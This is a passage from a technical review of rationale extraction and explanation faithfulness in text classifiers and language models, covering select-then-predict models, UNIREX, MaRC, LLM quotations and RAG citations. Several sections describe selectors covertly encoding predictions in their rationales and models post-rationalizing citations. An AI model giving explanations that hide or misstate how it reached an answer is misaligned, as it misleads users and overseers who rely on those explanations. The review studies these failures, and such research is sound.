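Here x_j is the real value, x̂_j is a value drawn at random from the same input's distribution, and m_j is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector chooses. An unselected temperature then looks like any other temperature, so the predictor cannot infer the selector's prediction from which inputs are missing. Hide&Seek also identified the eleventh input every time in the typical run, and its average identification rate stayed above 99.4% when the inputs were strongly correlated.

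The experiments used numerical data, images of digits and gene measurements, so it is unclear how well this would work for text. Random replacement words would turn a review into nonsense, and a predictor might learn to recognise the words that don't fit. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this risk in principle. In their theory, leakage is impossible only if the replacements also fit the selected inputs, which is hard to arrange. Since m_j can take any value between 0 and 1, the predictor may also receive part of an input that the selector mostly hid. Random replacements also would not stop a selector from deciding that a review is positive and then choosing "superb" to match.

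### Whether people can follow the selector

To see whether the selector might be making hidden decisions, Zheng and colleagues studied the 2016 model and the HardKuma model of Bastings and colleagues, both trained on film-review sentences with five possible labels. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "narrative" for "story", using BERT to find replacements that fitted the sentence and a dictionary database to confirm that the meanings were related. People who checked 100 of the new sentences said that 91 kept the original sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

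The researchers then counted how often the rationale changed even though the prediction stayed the same. It changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the 2016 model. Usually the model added or dropped only one word. For the 2016 model, 78.3% of these changes were at the replaced word, compared with 29.6% for HardKuma, where the change was often five or more words away.

The result for HardKuma is harder to interpret than it looks because its mask values can be fractions, and Zheng and colleagues counted any value above zero as selected. A word whose value moved from 0 to 0.01 would count as a change, although such a small shift would hardly affect the predictor.

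They also asked graduate students with experience in machine learning to predict the selector's behaviour. Each student saw ten examples of a sentence before and after a replacement, with the model's rationales. For 20 more sentences, they chose between the real pair of rationales and a false one. They were correct in 45 of 80 cases, where guessing would give about 40. The sample is small, and ten examples are not much to learn from, but the students clearly could not predict the selector's behaviour reliably.

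The experiments suggest that people can't rule out encoding by looking at a few rationales. If a rationale changes for no visible reason, they can't tell whether the change is harmless or a signal to the predictor. But the experiments don't show that either model was encoding, because a selector that isn't encoding can also be unstable when several words are almost equally good evidence.

### How often encoding arises unprompted

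Through ordinary training, L2X learned to represent digits by the position of a pixel, and INVASE learned to leave out the eleventh input, because the joint objective rewarded both. This is strong evidence that joint training normally produces encoding when the selector is powerful and the length limit is tight. But the evidence comes from images and artificial data, which are easier to train on than text and easier to check because the researchers know which inputs matter.

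For text, the evidence is less direct. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) trained models to select one sentence from a beer or hotel review and predict the rating from it. They report that such models often end up with poor rationales, so they trained three each time and kept the one with the lowest prediction loss. Even so, with the usual objective, the selected sentence was about the right aspect only 47.5% of the time for beer appearance and 23.1% for palate. The selector may have settled on a spurious correlation, the problem Plyler and Chi set out to solve, rather than encoded its prediction in the rationale. The hyphens that the 2016 model selected from negative beer reviews are a clearer case of encoding, because a hyphen contains no information about how a beer smells. Liu and colleagues describe such failures as collusion between the two stages,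 and they cite the argument that some earlier remedies are not guaranteed to prevent it.

Other results suggest that complete encoding is less common in published text models. When HardKuma selected words about a beer's appearance, nearly all of them were in sentences about appearance, so it was not relying mainly on hyphens or on the first word. A selector that passed on its own prediction perfectly would lose no accuracy compared with a classifier that reads the whole text, but text models usually lose some, as FRESH and HardKuma did on film-review sentences. These losses suggest that the selectors were not simply classifying the text and transmitting the answer, although poor training could also explain them.

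Neither argument rules out partial encoding or a dominant selector. A selector can take words from the right sentence about a beer's appearance and still choose the ones that best match a decision it has already made. In the film review, a selector could classify the text because of "but" and then choose "acting is truly superb", which would agree perfectly with the human rationale and pass EVAL-X. Detecting this would require evidence about how the selector works, but most papers on select-then-predict models report only the predictor's accuracy and the rationale's overlap with human annotations.

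## Predicting first and selecting evidence afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting openly first and selecting the evidence afterwards, because a selector may predict a label before it chooses any words. Their argument for this order starts with how people read a rationale.

### Summary or evidence

People tend to see intentions in things that have none. In a 1944 experiment that Jacovi and Goldberg cite, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who sees four words that a model highlighted will likewise form an idea of why it highlighted them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such ideas.

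A rationale can be viewed as a summary or as evidence. In the first view, it is made before anyone has decided on a label. A good summary contains everything that informed the decision, and its contents don't depend on the outcome. In the second view, the rationale is evidence for a decision already made, like the testimony a judge cites in a ruling after hearing the whole case. It has to support the decision, but it can leave things out.

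Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-then-predict models guarantee neither reading of the rationale. It can't be evidence for an earlier decision, because selection officially comes before prediction, and it may not be a neutral summary, because nothing rules out a dominant selector. They think the summary reading would be safe only if the selector had no access to the task, and they knew of no such model. The clinical trial pipelines come fairly close, because their selector learns which sentences doctors marked, not which answer is correct. But the doctors marked those sentences to support their answers.

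### What selecting first costs

Select-then-predict models also tend to make more mistakes than classifiers that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for three methods and calculated the percentage increase in errors over a full-text classifier. An increase of 100% means twice as many errors.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
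| SST (two labels) | 23% | 3% | 90% |
| SST (five labels) | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| AGNews | 33% | 199% | 50% |
| IMDB | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Evidence Inference | 37% | 85% | 10% |
| MultiRC | 31% | 75% | 0% |
| Movies | 160% | – | 20% |
| Beer reviews | 38% | 14% | – |

For FRESH alone, the increase in error ranges from zero on MultiRC to 90% on SST. These percentages are large partly because the full-text classifiers made few errors. The 90% corresponds to a fall in score from 90 to 81 in Jain and colleagues' results, and the 160% to a fall from 95 to 87.

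Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the table can't be used to rank the methods because their network architectures differ. The architecture matters a lot for HardKuma, the method of Bastings and colleagues. Its increase in error on SST is 3% in the table, but Jain and colleagues' BERT version scored 60 where the full-text classifier scored 90, which would be an increase of 300%. Some of the performance loss is also avoidable, since Li and colleagues later brought FRESH to within about a point of the full-text classifier on SST by improving the importance scores.

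People can give reasons for a decision without getting worse at making it, so Jacovi and Goldberg see no need for a model to lose accuracy when it gives a rationale. They attribute the loss to the selector summarising the text imperfectly. For some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, they doubt that the model should work from a summary at all.

### Predict, select, verify

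Their alternative has three steps:

1. The classifier m_p reads the full text x and predicts a label, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. A selector proposes a mask h.
3. The same classifier reads only the selected words. The rationale passes if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.90 on "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb". It gave 0.94 on "acting is truly superb" alone, so that rationale passes. It gave 0.35 on "The plot is thin but the" alone, so that rationale fails and the selector must select another.

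The classifier sets the label before the selector runs, so the selector can't cause it, whether through a Trojan explanation or a hidden decision. Accuracy is that of the full-text classifier, but the rationale may omit text the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg guarantee only that the selected text supports the prediction. They call this faithful by construction because the model does go through these steps, but that describes the procedure, not which words mattered.

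The classifier has to handle fragments as well as complete texts. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore used BERT, which is pre-trained to fill in masked words, and added randomly masked texts when they trained it on the task.

### Why this label and not another

Many selections can pass the check, and some are useless to a reader. To choose among them, Jacovi and Goldberg use a finding from social science that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank at all, but not why he chose water over tea. Philosophers call the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil.

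In a classifier, the fact is the predicted label c and the foil is some other label ĉ. The user picks a foil and highlights words h that seem to support it. If the classifier reads h alone and does not predict ĉ, the user has learned that it doesn't treat those words as enough evidence for ĉ. If it does predict ĉ, a program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction:

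h_c = the shortest mask that contains h and at least one more word, such that m_p(h_c ⊙ x) = c

Suppose a user thinks the film review should be classified as negative and highlights "plot is thin". The classifier predicts "negative" from those words alone. The program then tries adding each of the other seven words to the highlighted phrase, and finds that adding "superb" changes the prediction to "positive". The user now knows that the classifier treated the thin plot as negative evidence, and that "superb" was enough to outweigh it.

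In a real example, BERT labelled a business article as science and technology. The article reported that a software flaw in Siemens phones might hurt the company's earnings. Here the program automatically set h to the longest selection that BERT labelled correctly, which was the article without its headline. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the prediction to science and technology.

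A developer could use this to find out what causes the classifier's errors. But since any of the three words is enough, the developer can't tell from the result which of them mattered when all three were present. Jacovi and Goldberg give only a handful of examples, all errors they picked for illustration, and did not test whether the method helps users. The search can also take a lot of computation. If no single word is enough, a 700-word review has about 245,000 pairs of words to try.

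### What passing the check leaves open

Zheng and colleagues want the opposite order, with an unbiased selector gathering all the relevant evidence before the predictor weighs it. People already accept that the predictor is a black box, so Zheng and colleagues argue that no part of the model is interpretable if nobody understands how the words were chosen either. This objection applies to predict-select-verify, where an ordinary network reads the whole text and makes the decision. However, their own order is only informative if somebody understands the selector, and they know of no standard method for interpreting one, while Jacovi and Goldberg make a more modest claim that their method can meet.

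Zheng and colleagues also object that the contrastive procedure runs the classifier on sentences with masked words, where its predictions may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg train on randomly masked texts, which should reduce this problem, though a selector's choice of words is far from random.

A bigger weakness is that the check is easy to pass. Under the formal definition in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), the entire input is always sufficient, and larger subsets are more likely to be sufficient than smaller ones. Small subsets can pass easily too. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever a text contains "but" or "superb". Of the 1,024 possible selections from the film review, 768 contain at least one of these words and pass, including "Acting is truly superb" and "but" by itself. A selector that prefers sensible phrases would always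 show the first of these, so the reader would never learn that "but" alone also produces the prediction.

The check also compares only labels, so a rationale passes even if the probability of "positive" drops from 0.90 to 0.51. If the classifier has a default label, as does the one that predicts "no attack" for an empty comment, almost any harmless words pass as a rationale for that label. Passing therefore shows that the classifier can reach its prediction from the selected words, but not that it relied on them when it read the full text.

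The 2025 definition is stricter about the unselected words. It keeps the selected words fixed, draws the others at random from a realistic distribution, and requires the label to stay the same with probability at least δ. "Acting is truly superb" would then have to keep the review positive for most of the ways it might begin, including some more damning than a thin plot. Finding the smallest such subset for a trained classifier is computationally hard, and sampling the other words can produce unnatural inputs. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train a network to output a small sufficient subset together with its prediction. They report that this is much faster than searching afterwards, with comparable predictive performance. The subset may still be one of many that are small and sufficient, so the problem with "but" and "superb" remains.

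### Training one classifier for three aims

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, build the deletion tests into training. Their classifier reads the full text, and a separate extractor gives each word an importance score. The total loss is

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

where the α's are weights, L_task is the ordinary classification loss, and L_plaus penalises the extractor for scores that differ from the human rationale. The two faithfulness terms are

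L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(r) − CE(x)) + m_s

CE is the classifier's cross-entropy for the correct label, given the full text x, the rationale r or the complement x∖r. The margins m_c and m_s limit how much the classifier can gain. For the film review, CE(x) is 0.11 and CE(x∖r) is 1.05, so with a margin of 1 the comprehensiveness loss is 0.06. The loss reaches zero once the classifier's probability of "positive" given the complement falls to about 0.33.

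Chan and colleagues tested an extractor that is a separate language model and one that shares an encoder with the classifier. The table gives accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Full text | FRESH | A2R | UNIREX, separate | UNIREX, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Movies | 95.3 | 94.0 | 79.8 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
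| MultiRC | 69.8 | 64.5 | 36.4 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 | 90.5 | 90.6 |

UNIREX stays within about two points of the full-text classifier everywhere, as one would hope, since its classifier still reads the whole text. The gap between UNIREX and FRESH is probably exaggerated. Chan and colleagues ran FRESH with integrated gradients, which Li and colleagues found to be about 11 points worse than scaled attention on SST. Chan and colleagues also averaged results over rationales of 1% to 50% of the text, and 1% of an SST sentence is at most one word.

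The next table compares integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier with two versions of UNIREX. The first trains the classifier for accuracy and faithfulness and uses integrated gradients as the extractor. The second also trains for agreement with human rationales and uses a separate extractor. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AUPRC, which measures that agreement.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | UNIREX, no plausibility | UNIREX, all three aims |
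|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 / 0.258 / 0.50 | 0.292 / 0.171 / 0.48 | 0.319 / 0.167 / 0.86 |
| Movies | 0.134 / 0.219 / 0.09 | 0.505 / 0.122 / 0.09 | 0.283 / 0.216 / 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 / 0.222 / 0.19 | 0.505 / −0.071 / 0.19 | 0.135 / 0.165 / 0.72 |

On SST, the full version did best on all three scores. On Movies and MultiRC, it agreed far better with people but lost much of the gain in faithfulness, and on MultiRC its comprehensiveness was below that of the ordinary classifier. Chan and colleagues' headline result is that their best version beat the strongest competitors by 32.9% on an average of accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility, with every score rescaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. This average doesn't show the loss in faithfulness, because a large gain in plausibility can make up for it.

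There is a more serious reason to be careful with the faithfulness scores. Picking the top-scoring words is not a differentiable step, so the extractor with its own language model learns only from human rationales. The faithfulness terms train the classifier to respond to whatever the extractor picks. In other words, the classifier learns to fit the explanation. One of Chan and colleagues' own experiments on SST shows how far this can go. They trained classifiers with the faithfulness terms but used fixed recipes for the importance scores:

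| Importance scores | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.1 | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Human rationale | 93.8 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Reverse of human rationale | 93.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.0 | 0.292 | 0.171 |

Random scores gave higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients did on an ordinary classifier (0.119). Reversing the human rationale, so that the words people had *not* marked counted as important, gave about the same comprehensiveness as the human rationale itself. Sufficiency was worse in both cases, so the tests did detect some of the difference. Training may have made the classifiers really depend on the chosen words, which would make the explanations true, or it may only have taught them to be unsure when those words are missing. The ERASER scores can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because the classifiers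 were trained on those scores.

The effect of UNIREX carried over to new data. A UNIREX model trained on SST scored 0.265 for comprehensiveness on Yelp reviews, compared with 0.069 for integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. The two models had almost the same accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg would object to any training for plausibility. They argue that users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. A model that gives a convincing reason for a wrong answer turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. UNIREX is open to this objection because its extractor learns from rationales for the correct label, whatever the classifier predicts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but expect it to be small, since the classifier is also trained towards the correct label. Their expectation holds for most texts but fails when the classifier is wrong, and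 those errors are what a developer most wants to understand.

UNIREX's user study also gave no sign that highlights helped. Five people read 50 SST sentences and guessed the label. With UNIREX's highlights, their guesses matched the model's prediction 83.6% of the time. Their guesses matched the correct label 81.2% of the time with human highlights and 92.0% with no highlights. These figures are not strictly comparable with the first because the target was different.

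Unlike a predictor that sees only the rationale, UNIREX cannot guarantee that the other words had no effect on its prediction. Its sufficiency score on SST was 0.167 with a separate extractor and 0.113 with a shared encoder, whereas FRESH scores zero by design.

### Fitting a mask to a finished classifier

All these training methods produce a new classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, leave the classifier alone and fit a mask to each text. Their method, MaRC, gives every word a mask value λ between 0 and 1. As in the self-training method of 2025, the mask produces two altered texts: x̃ keeps the marked words and fades the rest into an uninformative filler, and x̃ᶜ does the reverse. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask, but not the classifier, to minimise

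−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

where L is the log-probability of label c. The first two terms reward a rationale that indicates c and a complement that doesn't. Ω_λ keeps the mask small, and Ω_σ favours phrases over single words. To get phrases, each word i has a weight w_i that spreads to its neighbours:

λ_j = sigmoid(Σ_i w_i exp(−d(i, j)²/σ_i))

Here d is the distance in words and σ_i sets how far the influence reaches. If "superb" has a weight of 3 and σ = 4, and all other weights are zero, the mask values are 0.95 for "superb", 0.91 for "truly", 0.75 for "is" and 0.58 for "acting". Distant words stay near 0.5 until the optimisation lowers their values.

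Optimising an input is risky because networks can make very confident predictions on inputs that look like noise to a person. Brinner and Zarrieß try to prevent this by spreading the weights and adding random noise at every step. On the Movies reviews, MaRC had a token F1 of 0.473 and an IOU F1 of 0.163, compared with 0.436 and 0.076 for LIME. Its sufficiency score was 0.028 and its comprehensiveness score was 0.518. Without the complement term, comprehensiveness fell to 0.304. Without the reward for phrases, comprehensiveness rose slightly to 0.535 but IOU F1 fell to 0.091, so favouring readable phrases reduced faithfulness very little, as measured by comprehensiveness.

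The method is slow because it needs hundreds of runs of the classifier, and a single text can take two to three minutes with BERT. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, by the same two researchers, avoids these repeated runs by teaching the classifier to output such masks in the same pass as its prediction. The table compares both methods with LIME and with Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how each one changes the output.

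| Method | Movies: sufficiency | Movies: comprehensiveness | Biology abstracts: sufficiency | Biology abstracts: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.005 | 0.603 | 0.097 | 0.406 |
| MaRC | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| Shapley sampling | −0.029 | 0.827 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Self-training | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

Self-training had the best comprehensiveness on both datasets, but the other three methods explain a different classifier, so part of its lead could come from the classifier and not the masks. It was also trained to make masks that do well on a test much like comprehensiveness. Unlike UNIREX, it does not train the classifier to label the altered texts, so the classifier has less opportunity to adapt to its own explanations. But one network produces both the mask and the label, so training the masks can still change how it classifies.

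MaRC avoids this problem because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Like LIME and Shapley sampling, it can explain a classifier that a hospital already uses. But the classifier made its prediction from the full text before MaRC faded any words, so the mask is a hypothesis about that prediction. The evidence for it comes from faded texts, which the classifier was never trained on.

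## Extracted evidence in large language models

UNIREX, MaRC and the self-training method all require access to a classifier's internals. A large language model writes text one token at a time and follows written instructions, so a user can ask it for a label and the words that support it. The same model both selects the words and predicts the label. What a reader can learn from the quoted words depends on the order of these two steps and on how much text the model has at each one.

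### Three ways to ask for a quotation

Suppose a user wants a label and a quotation for "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb". There are three ways to get them:

| Set-up | Order of the output | Text available when the model outputs the label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-then-quote | "Positive", then "acting is truly superb" | The whole review |
| Quote-then-answer | "acting is truly superb", then "positive" | The whole review and the quotation |
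| Quote-only | "acting is truly superb", then "positive" in a new session | The quotation |

In answer-then-quote, the model writes the quotation after the label, so it is a post-hoc explanation and cannot have influenced the label. A model that answered "positive" because of the word "but" could still quote the four words about the acting.

In quote-then-answer, the model can use its quotation when it writes the label. It can also ignore the quotation and rely on the word "but", because all ten words of the review are still in its input.

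In quote-only, a program copies the quotation into a new session that does not contain the review. This makes a select-then-predict model from two uses of one language model. It is the only one of the three that guarantees which part of the review the predictor received. As with other select-then-predict models, though, the model read the whole review when it chose the words, so it could have encoded its own prediction in the choice.

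*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. It also warns that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. Separation alone is not enough, because even if a user got the label in one session and the quotation in another, the label would still be based on the whole review.

A program also has to check that the quotation is in the text. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to quote evidence from contracts word for word. Only 59.7% of its quotations appeared verbatim in the contract. A misquoted passage is not a subset of the input, so a quote-only system that passes it on gives the predictor words that the selector made up.

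### What the guarantee costs with overdose reports

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* shows how much the guarantee lowers performance. Its 9,263 reports describe what investigators found at the scene of a death, and the task is to predict whether the death was an overdose. Experts listed 18 kinds of relevant evidence, such as a history of opioid use or powder at the scene. A small selector, trained on sentences that large models had labelled, extracts every sentence containing any of this evidence. A language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, then predicts the label. The table gives macro F1.

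| Input to the predictor | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Extracted sentences and full report | 0.829 | 0.831 |

The paper describes the extracted sentences alone as significantly worse than the full report. Llama did lose about three points, but for Qwen3 the difference was 0.001. Both models did best when given both the sentences and the full report, perhaps because the sentences direct the model to the important parts of a long report. Keeping the guarantee therefore means scoring five to seven points below the best set-up. The sentences alone still did better than a rule-based system already in use, which scored 0.721 and needs people to annotate each report.

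The selector learns only which sentences mention the experts' 18 kinds of evidence, not whether a death was an overdose. This makes its extract less likely to contain a hidden prediction than one from a jointly trained model, and closer to the neutral summary that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind. The extract still isn't entirely neutral, because the experts chose the 18 kinds for their value in predicting overdoses.

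The selector also makes mistakes. In one overdose case, it extracted sentences saying that investigators found no illicit drugs and that the family knew of no drug use, and the predictor answered "no". The three large models that provided the selector's training labels agreed only moderately, with a κ of 0.361. Expert corrections raised the selector's F1 from 0.602 to 0.684.

One advantage of the design is that an expert can correct the extract before the predictor uses it. If the extracted sentences are the only input, deleting a misleading one keeps it from the predictor. In the more accurate version, the predictor also receives the full report, which still contains that sentence, so the correction may have no effect.

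### Deletion tests on quoted words

In most studies of language models' quotations, the model answers first and then quotes supporting text. This order doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on the quoted text, so researchers have to test whether it did. ERASER's faithfulness scores are calculated from label probabilities, but many language models are available only through services that return text without them. Researchers therefore often count how many labels change when the quoted text is removed from the input or given alone.

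In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words needed to determine a text's label. A program replaced those words with "[REDACTED]", and the model was asked to classify the altered text in a new session, where it could also answer "unknown". If the model could no longer classify the text, the researchers counted the explanation as faithful. In a second version, the model redacted the text itself.

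Results for Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four tasks varied with both the model and the task. The lists from the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, were faithful for judging whether one text follows from another and for simple artificial stories about where people are, but not for film reviews. The much smaller Mistral model's lists were far better than any other model's for film reviews, but when the models did the redacting, the larger Falcon model did best on that task.

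Rewording the prompts made little difference, so bad prompts probably don't explain the failures. But a failure doesn't prove that the model ignored the listed words. A film review often repeats its verdict, while the artificial stories usually contain just two words that matter. A pass is also ambiguous, because the redaction marks themselves might prompt the answer "unknown". Redacting random words would help test this.

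In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) prompted models to list the most important words and compared these with the top words from gradient scores. They allowed each method as many words as annotators had marked, then masked the words and counted how many predicted labels changed. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed on e-SNLI after the researchers fine-tuned the models.

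| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Highest gradient scores | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Human rationale | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Every word | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the words they listed changed fewer labels than masking random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, so the program masked less. On short medical biographies, masking the listed words changed 9% to 16% of labels, compared with 1% to 5% for random words, but masking the words chosen by the best gradient method changed more labels for every model.

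The test worked only with fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, masking every word changed none of the labels that Mistral and Llama 2 assigned on e-SNLI. Llama 2 labelled more than 80% of the sentence pairs "entailment" regardless of their content, so no rationale could have scored well.

Fayyaz and colleagues also measured agreement with human rationales. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 52.5 on e-SNLI and 60.8 on the biographies, about two to three times the scores for random words. The deletion results cover only the three open models, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo's more plausible words were also more faithful.

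In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for a label, then for evidence copied word for word, and then for a short written explanation. They measure comprehensiveness as the share of labels that change when they mask the quoted words. They measure sufficiency as the share that stay the same when they mask everything else, so higher sufficiency is better here. The table gives the results on English texts.

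| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Qwen | 0.847 | 0.657 | 0.312 | 0.595 |
| e-SNLI | Llama | 0.791 | 0.583 | 0.378 | 0.453 |
| FEVER | Qwen | 0.782 | 0.271 | 0.618 | 0.198 |
| FEVER | Llama | 0.731 | 0.201 | 0.693 | 0.112 |
| HateXplain | Qwen | 0.714 | 0.651 | 0.301 | 0.325 |
| HateXplain | Llama | 0.689 | 0.754 | 0.227 | 0.294 |

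On e-SNLI and HateXplain, the quoted words clearly mattered, since masking them changed most labels. But when the models were given only the quoted words, they kept the same label only about as often as random guessing among three labels would. The quotations may have left out necessary context, or the models may have handled heavily masked text badly. FEVER shows the opposite pattern, with most labels staying the same without the quoted evidence.

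The main experiment used texts translated into four other languages and changed only the language of the written explanation. For Hindi e-SNLI texts, asking Qwen to write its explanation in English instead of Hindi lowered comprehensiveness from 0.719 to 0.461. Agreement with human rationales rose from 0.417 to 0.467, and accuracy barely changed. Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of dataset, language and model.

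In one example, the text states that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella, and the model has to predict whether she used the umbrella because of the rain. When asked to explain its answer in Hindi, Qwen quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its label. It quoted only the rain when asked to explain in English, and masking that did not change the label. The explanation's language should not affect the evidence for the label, so it's hard to regard such quotations as a record of how the model reached its answer.

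### Better answers without better evidence

Nayakanti and colleagues tested newer models on ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs every contract with the same 17 statements. The model decides whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B (0.808 against 0.747), but both had an F1 of 0.493 for agreement with the marked evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than GPT-5.2 but agreed better with the marked evidence.

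Fine-tuning Qwen on the correct answers alone, without any evidence, raised accuracy to 0.896, evidence F1 to 0.564, and the share of verbatim quotations from 59.7% to 72.9%. A more elaborate method trained the model on its own and a larger model's quotations whenever the answer was correct. It gave an accuracy of 0.797 and an evidence F1 of 0.556.

Training on answers alone improves quotations partly because it corrects wrong "not mentioned" answers. A model that answers "not mentioned" gives no quotation and therefore misses all the marked evidence, so correcting that answer raises evidence F1 even if the model becomes no better at choosing passages. The study used one training run per method, and it measured plausibility, not whether the model used what it quoted.

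### Citations in retrieval systems

Many question-answering systems search for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. A citation serves as a rationale because it presents part of the input as the source of a statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also causally affected the statement.

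Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a passage to match. In their example, a system answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that states this. The citation is correct, but a reader can't tell from the passage whether the model used it to produce the answer or added it afterwards.

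To test for it, they used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters designed for cited answers. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, added the phrase to a different passage, and ran the model again. Among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

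Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

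For relevant but uncited passages, the citation followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues had used, and in 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% on three other datasets. The control mattered most for passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. When the researchers counted any citation of the altered passage, the rates were 79% to 90%, but the rate without the planted words was 100% because they had chosen passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations for the statement in question, the effect was 11% to 20%. This difference does not explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported, since they also looked for citations of the same statement, but they had no control.

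Khan and Bhuyan slightly overstate their result when they describe it as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia. The test measures how often a citation moves when matching words appear elsewhere, and the original citation may have been faithful. They also acknowledge that the altered passage now contains the words, so a model that cites it could be following instructions literally. A citation that stays in place may still be a post-rationalization.

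The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None was detectably better, and one was three points worse on one dataset. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it doesn't rule out an improvement in normal use.

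van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find out which of them controlled the citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, one important value was at the word "Uganda" in the question, and it depended on whether the passage also contained that word. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

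Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by amplifying the parts of the network that promoted citations. They conclude that the computation that determines whether the model cites can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. This is stronger evidence than the planting tests because it concerns the mechanism, but it comes from one fairly small model and questions about single facts. A shared name is also a reasonable clue that a passage is relevant, though it doesn't show that the model took the answer from that passage.

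Citing exact words instead of whole passages makes an answer easier to check. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that for a Qwen model, its method of writing exact snippets into the answer raised the score for finding the right words from 6.18 to 24.23 but lowered the score for finding the right documents from 58.08 to 49.25. The paper also warns that when a system chooses quotations by similarity after writing the answer, the most similar text may not be the most faithful evidence.

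### When the model already knows the answer

Deletion scores assume that a model cannot give its answer without the evidence. A language model may have learned the answer in training. Suppose the input contains the passage about Germany's capital and another saying that Berlin has the best night-life. Two models, one of which already knows the capital, might give "Berlin" these invented probabilities:

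| Input besides the question | Model that knows | Model that does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Capital passage only | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Night-life passage only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| No passage | 0.94 | 0.02 |

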